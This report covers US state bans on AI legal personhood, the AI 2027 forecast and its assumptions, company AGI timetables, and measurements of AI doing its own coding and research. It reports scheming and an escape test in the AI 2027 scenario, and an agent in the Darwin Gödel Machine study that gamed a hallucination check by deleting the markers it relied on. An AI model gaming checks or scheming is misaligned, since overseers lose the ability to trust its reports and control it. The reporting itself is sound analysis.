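| Utah | In force since May 2024 | Forbids courts, the legislature and other public bodies to grant or recognise personhood in AI and ten other categories |
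| Tennessee | In force since April 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the word "person" in the state code |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House in March 2026, then stalled in the Senate | Would make clear that AI systems are not persons and cannot hold legal rights |
| Ohio | Introduced in September 2025, still pending in June 2026 | Would declare AI nonsentient and bar it from personhood and marriage |
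| Missouri | Introduced, not law by June 2026 | Would declare AI non-sentient and bar it from marriage, company roles and owning property |
| South Carolina and Washington | Introduced, not law by June 2026 | Would copy Utah's list of eleven categories |

The measures differ more than such a list suggests. The Regulatory Review counts North Dakota's among the laws that declare AI can't be a person, but Liebman shows that legislators removed the ban before passing the bill. The original bill would also have denied personhood to corporations and government bodies. Tennessee's law is also a definition. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) describes a bill under which machines would not count as "persons", "life" or "natural persons". The bill-tracking site FastDemocracy mentions only "person" in its summary of the enacted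 version. Such a definition governs how judges read existing laws, but the legislature could still pass a new law that gives AI a specific right.

Idaho's ban on legal personhood for AI, the earliest, took effect in July 2022, nearly five months before the release of ChatGPT, and was not prompted by fear of chatbots. Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots, and said that environmental groups were using personhood to stop people from using natural resources. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals", which in biology includes humans. The text that became law, in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023), has "nonhuman animals". In Washington state, a legislator introduced a similar bill three months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to a river, and the bill listed AI alongside weather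 and astronomical objects.

Sponsors of the more recent bills talk more about AI, mainly about liability. Thaddeus Claggett, who introduced the Ohio bill, told News From The States that courts must hold the human being responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". The European advisory committee had made much the same argument in 2017. The Ohio bill would keep companies liable and also decide whether machines have feelings, though lawmakers can do the first without the second. Claggett also appealed to the religious idea that God made humans in his own image. Two directors of a research group on citizenship replied, also in News From The States, that the bill would rule on a question of metaphysics.

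A legislature gives up almost nothing by banning AI personhood, because no AI has any rights to lose. In *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, an official assessment of the Ohio bill, Meeker (2025) expected no direct effect on public finances. This may help explain why such bills pass so easily once they reach a vote. Oklahoma's passed the House 94 to 2, and Tennessee's passed 93 to 2.

The legal effect of Utah's ban is uncertain. The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) defines personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of another kind of person. A judge could read the law as forbidding only the full set of rights and obligations, which would leave room to give an AI a single right, or as forbidding any of them. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings cases on behalf of animals, sued the state, arguing in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025)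 that the law is vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026.

Neither Idaho's law nor Utah's clearly closes Bayern's loophole. Idaho's exempts companies and other business entities that state law already recognised, and Utah's list doesn't include companies. Liebman cites an article by the legal scholar Linda Halsey, who thinks Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the personhood of companies that AI runs. Missouri's bill comes closer to addressing Bayern's arrangement because it would keep AI out of corporate roles, according to Fox News.

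Tony Rost, who runs the organisation The Harder Problem, argued in The Regulatory Review that these laws close the question permanently. He would prefer a ban that expires after ten years unless legislators renew it, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed. "Permanently" is too strong, because an ordinary majority can repeal any of these statutes, including Utah's attempt to restrict its own legislature. But Rost is right that none of them requires anyone to reconsider the question, so they could last a long time.

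### What a date would depend on

The examples show that personhood requires neither ability nor public belief in a mind, and neither is enough to secure it. In every case a legislature, a court or another authority had to act. Ability and belief still matter because they affect what voters and companies ask of lawmakers. An AI that manages billions of dollars may create demand for clearer rules on ownership, and a public that thinks AI can suffer may want to protect it. But so far, lawmakers who have considered AI personhood have nearly always preferred to keep people and companies responsible.

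Forecasters also have no trend to extend, since no AI system has ever had enforceable rights in its own name. Legislators can act quickly once they want something. Tennessee's bill became law less than 15 months after its introduction in February 2025, and Idaho's ban came into force less than five months after Nichols introduced her first draft. The best evidence about the next year or two is therefore the bills that legislators have already filed. The American bills run counter to British Telecom's forecast, and supporters of AI rights in Idaho and Utah would first have to get a ban repealed or overturned.

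A bet on AI personhood needs wording that settles the disputed cases in advance. If the question is "Will an AI become a legal person by 2040?", people could argue that Sophia already qualifies, or that one of Bayern's companies would. A better question is whether, by the end of 2040, a national legislature or supreme court will have given an AI system an enforceable right to own property or to sue in its own name, other than through a company. Announcements, honorary titles and patents that merely name an AI as inventor would not count. Nothing that has happened so far would qualify.

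The date depends heavily on which right is being forecast. Caviola and Saad's respondents gave digital minds a 40% chance of existing by 2040 and expected only limited support for civil rights ten years after the first one appears. Someone who accepts those figures has little reason to expect AI systems to vote before 2050. A narrow right, such as holding a fund to pay for damage, could come much sooner, because a legislature could grant it to a machine that nobody believes is conscious.

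## Dated scenarios and company schedules since 2024

*AI 2027*, the best-known timetable of the 2020s, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research and builds machines that outperform people at every intellectual task by December 2027. The scenario sets no date for AI to gain legal rights. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. The AI Futures Project released it in April 2025 together with the calculations behind it, so readers can trace most of the dates to particular assumptions.

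### Four milestones in nine months

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines four milestones and estimates how much AI would speed up research at each one. A speed-up of 5 means a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in five weeks without AI. The figure covers only better algorithms and training data, because new chips take too long to produce in large numbers.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Month in the scenario | Speed-up | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
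|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match the company's best programmer, at 30 times the speed and with 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers | March 2027 | 5 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the best researcher in everything, at the same speed and in the same numbers | August 2027 | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Do AI research vastly better than the best person | November 2027 | 250 | 95 |
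| Artificial superintelligence | Do every cognitive task vastly better than the best person | December 2027 | 2,000 | |

In the story, AI speeds up OpenBrain's research by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. By March, OpenBrain has an AI workforce equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times normal speed. Its research goes only four times as fast because experiments need time on scarce chips and people still decide which ones to run.

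The authors did not think this exact sequence was likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, they still thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were later. A year with only a 20% chance can be the most likely one if no other year has a higher chance.

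### From the length of a task to a date

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when AI would become a superhuman coder, partly by extending the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. In March 2025, the best model's horizon was about 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every three and a half months since 2024. They chose a doubling time of 4.5 months.

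They also needed to know how long a horizon a superhuman coder would have. Jurkovic's middle estimate was a month and a half of work, or about 250 hours, which is a thousand times 15 minutes and takes ten doublings. Lifland's was ten years of work, or 20,000 hours, which takes a little over sixteen. The result also depends on whether the doubling time stays fixed. They gave a 40–45% chance to a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Simple arithmetic from these figures gives four dates:

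| Horizon required | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years of work | April 2031 | April 2028 |

Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models in-house than they release. They also assumed AI would speed up its own development. When they ran the simulation with wide ranges around most of these figures, each got a median of 2027.

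The required horizon is the weakest input. Lifland's 80% range for it ran from one month of work to 1,200 years, a difference of nearly fourteen doublings, which would take more than five years at 4.5 months per doubling.

Lifland put more weight on a second method. It starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that people work on for up to eight hours. It then adds time for what those tasks leave out, such as very large codebases and projects with no automatic score. His middle estimates for these gaps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 rate of progress, but he expected help from AI to shorten that time. This method gave him a median of 2028. His overall median, which also allowed for politics, economics and other outside factors, was 2030, and Jurkovic's was 2028.

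Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch also used the second method, but got 2032, and their overall forecast was 2033. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives some of their reasons. One is that a team of AI agents has to decide which approach to try first, who does which part and how to combine the results. The forecasters also thought working inside a model makes it hard to consider everything that could go wrong.

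### A curve that arrives whatever the data

The main technical criticism is that the superexponential trend makes the horizon infinite by a fixed date, whatever its starting value. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. Yudkowsky's 1996 series also had a finite total, of four years.

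If the best model of March 2025 had managed only 15-second tasks, it would have been sixty times worse than it really was. Models would then meet Lifland's ten-year requirement more than two years later with a fixed doubling time, but less than four months later on the shrinking schedule. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed 10% shrinkage, and hardly at all on the measurements meant to support it.

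Lifland answered that anyone who assumes a much shorter horizon today should also think it less likely that doubling times have begun to shrink. He and Jurkovic had also given two reasons to expect them to shrink. For people, going from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller step than going from one day to two. And if machines ever handle work of any length as well as people do, their horizon must become infinite on some date. These are fair arguments for some acceleration, but neither implies the 10% figure.

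In May 2025 Lifland revised the model so that the chance of each doubling taking less time than the last starts lower and rises as the horizon grows. He also modelled diminishing returns to research more carefully, which made the biggest difference. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 with the task-length method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 with the second method.

The group later found a bug in how its code handled the gradual speed-up from AI. In the group's example, AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end. The factor at the halfway point should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The bug made the model's median about nine months too early. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old model that December and put full automation of coding three to five years later.

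### How the speed-up shortens each gap

Kokotajlo and Lifland dated the later milestones by estimating how long people would need without AI and then dividing by the speed-up. For the gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher, they estimated four years. A constant speed-up of 5 would cut that to nearly ten months, and a constant 25 would cut it to two. They had the speed-up rise exponentially from 5 to 25 as the work progressed, so after a fraction *x* of the work it is 5 × 5ˣ. The time needed is then:

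(4/5) × ∫₀¹ 5⁻ˣ dx = 0.8 × (1 − 1/5)/ln 5 ≈ 0.40 years

That is nearly five months, which matches the scenario's step from March to August. Their simulation gave a slightly shorter median, 0.3 years, because it included a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher.

The 19 years for the next gap come from an assumption about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the field would have done about ten years' worth of research by the time an AI matched a company's median researcher, and that five more years would bring the AI level with the best one, increasing the total by half. They defined the next jump as twice as large, so the total has to grow by half twice more, to 15 × 1.5² = 33.75, which requires about 19 more years of research. With a speed-up that rises from 25 to 250, those 19 years would take three and a half months.

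If going from the median researcher to the best one takes ten years instead of five, the same formula gives 60 years, and the calendar gap grows to about eleven months. Kokotajlo and Lifland also worked out this case and did not treat it as far-fetched. For the last gap, from a superintelligent researcher to superintelligence in everything, their 80% range for humans working without AI help was 2.4 years to a million years.

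The speed-ups also rest on thin evidence. For the 25-fold figure, they started from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers about how much slower they would work with a tenth of the computing power, and adjusted the answer downwards. They also asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the best person there.

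Some critics think bottlenecks would keep the speed-ups far lower. They argue that if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that an AI with better judgement could choose more informative experiments, so the company would need fewer. Their reply answers the critics' argument, but it makes the forecast depend on how much better than people AI can get at choosing experiments, which nobody has measured.

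### The authors mark their own work

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project found that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the pace it had predicted for 2025, and judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace.

- **Coding test:** the scenario had AI solving 85% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%.
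- **Revenue:** OpenAI's annual rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.
- **Valuation:** the scenario had a company worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI got there in October.
- **The race:** OpenBrain was three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The real gap between the top American companies looked more like two months at most.

Flaws in the coding test may partly explain the result. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that at least 82 of the 500 problems have tests that reject correct solutions.

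If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 would become 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 would become 51. The rise from automated coding to superintelligence would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved this period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

The 65% depends on several choices, including how the predictions are averaged and which curve task lengths are compared with. The group averaged over categories of prediction because seven of the fifteen predictions are about computing power, and it did not want those to dominate. Averaging the fifteen individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Task lengths had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the 2025 model that ends in March 2027. They had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the curve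 that the group originally published, which it had drawn wrongly.

The scores for how much AI speeds up research are the most doubtful, because they compare one of the forecasters' guesses with another. One author explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this category did so badly mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. According to the same comment, revenue was further ahead of the forecast than before.

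The group published every prediction and verdict in a spreadsheet, which readers can use to argue for 84% instead. BT never published a similar record for its 85%. A bigger limitation is that the 2025 forecasts mostly extended existing trends. The dramatic part of the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research by a factor of 5 and then 25, and results from 2025 are little evidence of whether that will happen. The authors called the forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest. The superhuman coder isn't due until March 2027, so all four windows were still open in October 2026.

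### Later, then earlier again

The group's forecasts moved later during 2025. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount, partly because METR had updated its measurements. In August, AI Futures Project reported that its dates had moved slightly earlier again.

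These medians are for a different milestone from the one in *AI 2027*. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. It doesn't have to be 30 times faster than the best programmer, so part of the gap between the 2025 dates and the 2026 dates comes from the difference in definition. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' Q3.5 update, which gave a date of 2027, used another milestone, based on research instead of coding.

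AI Futures Project has also stopped relying mainly on task lengths. Its *Beyond The Last Horizon* had defended their use by arguing that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start". But METR said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Task length is also only loosely linked to ability. For a superhuman coder to arrive in March 2027, the 80% horizon (the length of task that an AI completes 80% of the time) would have to reach about three working weeks by the end of 2026 under the old model, and about a year under the new one.

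*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) therefore now gives the most weight in its model to uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the work. It is easier to say how much uplift an automated coder would provide than how long its tasks would be, but the update acknowledges that uplift is harder to measure. Uplift also caused the most trouble in the group's own grading.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's dates

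AI companies have also published target dates, which they have some power to meet. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might completely fail to achieve them.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached the first goal. It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and made the measurements, so the claim that it met the goal on schedule is its own judgment. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful runs on tasks of four to eight hours. The definition allows for human direction, but a human intern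 who needed that much help with a day's work would not usually be given a project lasting several days.

The second goal is harder to assess. OpenAI has described the researcher as a system that can carry out larger research projects on its own, but has not said how large. Outsiders could judge whether the goal had been met if a few sample projects were chosen in advance.

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as a remote worker does, and work on its own for hours, days or even weeks. Anthropic didn't specify a test for these abilities or who would judge them. How long the AI can work on its own looks the easiest to check. In June 2026 the company wrote that if the trend continued, AI could in 2027 manage tasks that take a person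 weeks.

*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, proposes to count Anthropic's prediction as clearly false if AIs obviously can't do what it implies by the start of July 2027. They should at least be able to automate AI research fully or almost fully. Employees of AI companies could check this fairly easily, but outsiders might have to wait if a company didn't release its best model. Redwood Research gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true and wished that Anthropic had also published intermediate forecasts, so that people could tell sooner whether the prediction was on track.

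### A list without a model

Most popular timetables have no calculations behind them. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman dated agents that do real cognitive work to 2025. He wrote that systems that can work out novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, and that robots that can do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027.

Altman's list is nearly impossible to score because two of its milestones are too vague. A month before the essay, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a new way to multiply certain matrices in fewer steps, so on a loose reading the 2026 milestone had already been met. Robots have also done tasks in the real world since a General Motors factory installed one in 1961. Altman presumably meant something more impressive in both cases, but he did not say what.

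*AI 2027* depends on many more estimates that could be wrong. A reader who doubts the 10% shrinkage or the 19 years can change the figure and see how the date moves, as Moravec's readers could with the price of computing. The calculations can also make a guess look more certain than it is, and in December 2025 the group added a note that its forecasts rely substantially on intuitive judgement.

### Where rights and prosperity went

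These timetables still include higher living standards, but mostly as a consequence of the other stages. Altman expects the world to get richer quickly enough for governments to consider policies they could not afford before, but he gives no measure or date. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a basic income and foreign aid end poverty by about 2029, even in developing countries. The group behind the scenario tracks company revenue and valuations as signs of AI's real-world value, but those figures don't show whether anyone else is better off.

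Legal personhood has almost disappeared from these timetables. None of the four milestones in *AI 2027* concerns legal status, and neither company has set a date for AI rights. The scenario mentions an AI rights activist only as part of a test, in which OpenBrain's safety team falsely tells its model that the activist has broken in and wants to free it, to find out whether the model would try to escape.

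Concern about controlling AI has replaced the earlier focus on rights. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, the American government draws up plans to attack Chinese data centres, and by September the company's best AI is scheming against it. Moravec could concentrate on pensions and votes because he thought engineers could build robots to enjoy their servitude. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think nobody yet knows how to make an AI reliably want what its developers intend.

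These scenarios also leave little time for legislation. Tennessee took more than a year to pass a bill excluding AI from the definition of "person", longer than the nine months the fictional company OpenBrain takes to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence.

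## How far AI now improves its own software

Self-improvement can mean that AI writes code, that it carries out research directed by people, or that it produces a better successor without people. Most timetables treat these as one milestone. By October 2026, AI systems were writing most of the new code at some companies and doing part of the research, but no leading company claimed to have a system that could build its successor alone.

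### How much of the code AI writes

By their own counts, Google and Anthropic now use AI to write a growing share of their code. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025 he put the share at well over 30%. The share rose faster at Anthropic. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

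The share of code attributed to AI depends heavily on what companies count. In June 2024, Google's engineers reported that AI supplied half of the characters in new code, excluding pasted text. Four months later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a figure of about 25%. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code that never reach production.

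Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% is 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. Engineers are probably not typing more than they used to. The 20% includes files that other software generates and lines by Claude that Anthropic's tracking missed.

A share of code also doesn't show who decided what to write or whether the code was worth having. A thousand lines of routine tests count for as much as a thousand lines that make training cheaper. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic lists it as work that would not otherwise have happened, so it didn't save the company four years. Anthropic says the eightfold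 increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

### Research that people direct

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains its scale, which comes from the research group Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

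Claude led 26% of Anthropic's measured AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the measured work was rated AL3 or above, and none was rated AL5. Anthropic based these ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

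The share could also rise without AI taking over anything that people used to do. Suppose Claude leads 1 of 100 tasks, then takes on 34 more that nobody would have bothered with before. It now leads 35 of 134, or 26%, while people still lead the same 99. The index may not weight tasks this way, but Anthropic's engineers do say they use Claude for a lot of extra work.

Anthropic has a cleaner measure of how well its models do one small piece of research. It gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Because the task stays the same, the results can be compared across models. But Anthropic warns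 against treating the 52-fold gain as a speed-up in real training, since the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

Judgement about what to try next is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had pursued an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged each suggestion against the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. There was plenty of room to do better, because the researcher had gone wrong in all of these cases. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

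OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) cites staff use of agents as evidence for the company's claim that it has developed an automated research intern. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. These figures don't measure how much the agents achieved, since an agent can spend eight hours on a dead end. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it.

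All these results come from companies testing their own products. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside test using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. The researchers gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of AI use and additional computing power for experiments. The team that wrote each paper then graded the agent's version as conference reviewers would.

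The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible directions, close to those the human teams had taken, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both finished early, with less than half the AI budget spent.

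Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model probably didn't cause them. Companies have since released stronger models, but the result fits Anthropic's own account, in which Claude matches skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing goals.

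The agents do far better when people have already decided how to score the answer. In another Anthropic experiment, agents studied whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

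### Systems that edit code bearing on themselves

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues described in 2025, improves programs by a repeated search:

1. People supply a working program, mark the parts that may change and write code that scores any version.
2. AlphaEvolve picks good earlier versions and shows them to Google's Gemini language models.
3. The models propose changes.
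4. The scoring code runs each new version, and the better ones join the pool for later rounds.

AlphaEvolve can indirectly improve itself because it runs on Gemini and has improved code that Google uses to train Gemini. It made one important operation 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%. Its language models, scoring code and search procedure stayed fixed while it worked, so it could benefit only when Google trained the next Gemini. Each round of improvement therefore takes months, and a 1% saving is small.

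The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues built in the same year, comes closer to Yudkowsky's seed AI because it edits its own code. It begins with one coding agent, a language model plus the program that gives it tools and instructions. The agent studies records of tasks it failed, proposes a change to its own program and writes the new version. The new version attempts a set of programming problems. If it still works, it joins an archive from which the system picks the next agent to modify. Weak versions can stay in the archive because a poor design may lead to a good one later.

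After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in the SWE-bench test, up from 20% for the first agent, and 31% of those in a second test, Polyglot, up from 14%. It had acquired better editing tools and had begun to produce several solutions and choose between them. The gain was smaller when the original agent had to make all the modifications, so improving an agent's programming did help it make the next modification. But the underlying language model and the rules for running the archive never changed, and with the same model, better tools can improve performance only up to a point.

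As a side project to the experiment, Zhang and colleagues scored agents on whether they stopped inventing the results of tools they had never run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the check relied on.

Developers have since built similar loops for other parts of AI work, and Kirgis and colleagues list several from 2026. Autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model and tests each edit against a fixed measure of training quality or efficiency. Prime Intellect's agents searched for faster ways to train a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and beat the human baseline. AIDE2, from the company Weco, improves the tools and instructions of an automated experimenter. It tests each change on separate benchmarks, which makes it harder for a change to succeed by exploiting quirks in one test.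 In all of these projects, a program can score the results.

### A better successor without people

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes AI that helps with research from AI systems that generate, evaluate and implement one improvement after another with little human direction. A successor could come from many agents, automated tests and a data centre, not only from a single program rewriting itself, provided that each round of improvement makes the next more productive. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds a condition that an outsider could test. Each successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources.

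Results on Anthropic's training-code task meet part of that condition, since each recent model has made a larger improvement than earlier ones on the same problem. But people at Anthropic directed the development of those models, and nobody has published how much Claude contributed to the increase from 3 to 52.

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. This is the nearest public example of a model making another model, though Luna is not a better successor to Sol. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the models does not mention Sol's role in training Luna.

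### When the feedback speeds up

If AI systems did all the research, better software would supply more AI researchers on the same chips, but each further improvement would probably be harder to find. Which effect is stronger depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency doubles when software reaches the same ability with half the computing power.

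The time between doublings follows from *r*:

1. For efficiency to double, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before.
3. If effort grows in step with efficiency, researchers get through twice as much work per month after each doubling.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

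If the first doubling takes a year, the next four go like this:

| *r* | Each doubling takes | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 months |
| 1 | The same time | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 12, 16.2, 21.7, 29.3, 39.4 | 119 months |

With *r* = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months, so it must stop applying before then. Solomonoff's equations had the same feature in a more extreme form, because research never became harder in them. With *r* = 0.7, AI still does all the research and keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

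In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated a quantity equivalent to *r* at about 1, on the boundary. They divided the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort, choosing estimates in which efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year. They based the figure for effort on the growth of AI companies' staff (two to three times a year) and of the world's stock of AI chips (3.3 times a year).

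Other estimates of software progress imply very different values of *r*. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 2.5 times a year for the first stage of training at the largest scales and 10 times a year for the whole process. If research effort triples every year, these imply *r* values of 0.83 and 2.1. Forethought's researchers used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in 2025, with a central value of 1.2. The data therefore can't yet show whether the true value is above or below 1.

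### What limited computing power does to the loop

The calculation with *r* assumes that research effort keeps pace with efficiency, but research also requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's computing for research and development was used for the final training of models, and most of the rest for experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, doubling the number of AI researchers would mostly mean longer waits for chips. Economists have tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but their results are inconclusive.

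An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are scarce. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on its unreleased model Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips assigned to one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers used more chips for other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

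Some software improvements also help only on larger machines. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which ability equals the amount of computing used in training multiplied by the smaller of that amount and the quality of the software. With 10 units of computing, raising software quality from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 has no effect until the company buys more chips. But companies may have found this kind of improvement mainly because they were buying more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for improvements that don't require more of them.

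The loop can also stall when AI is good at improving only part of the process. Suppose training a model has two steps that cost $50 each, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from $100 to $50.50, so efficiency less than doubles, and making that step even cheaper would save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, with the fastest gains where a computer can check the answer easily, as in AlphaEvolve's work and Anthropic's training-code task.

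### Whether the loop already sustains itself

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, went further the same month in *An Alien Mind*, writing that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that the recent speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Both men were arguing for caution, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called on companies to slow down. Both have seen evidence that outsiders have not seen and therefore cannot check.

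Amodei's claim is true if it means that AI now contributes to building better AI. Cunningham and colleagues asked the harder question of whether progress would keep speeding up if the number of people and chips stopped growing. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In past data, a 1% gain in software efficiency came with a rise of about 0.065 points on the index. If *r* is 1, the loop sustains itself only if that rise increases research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point.

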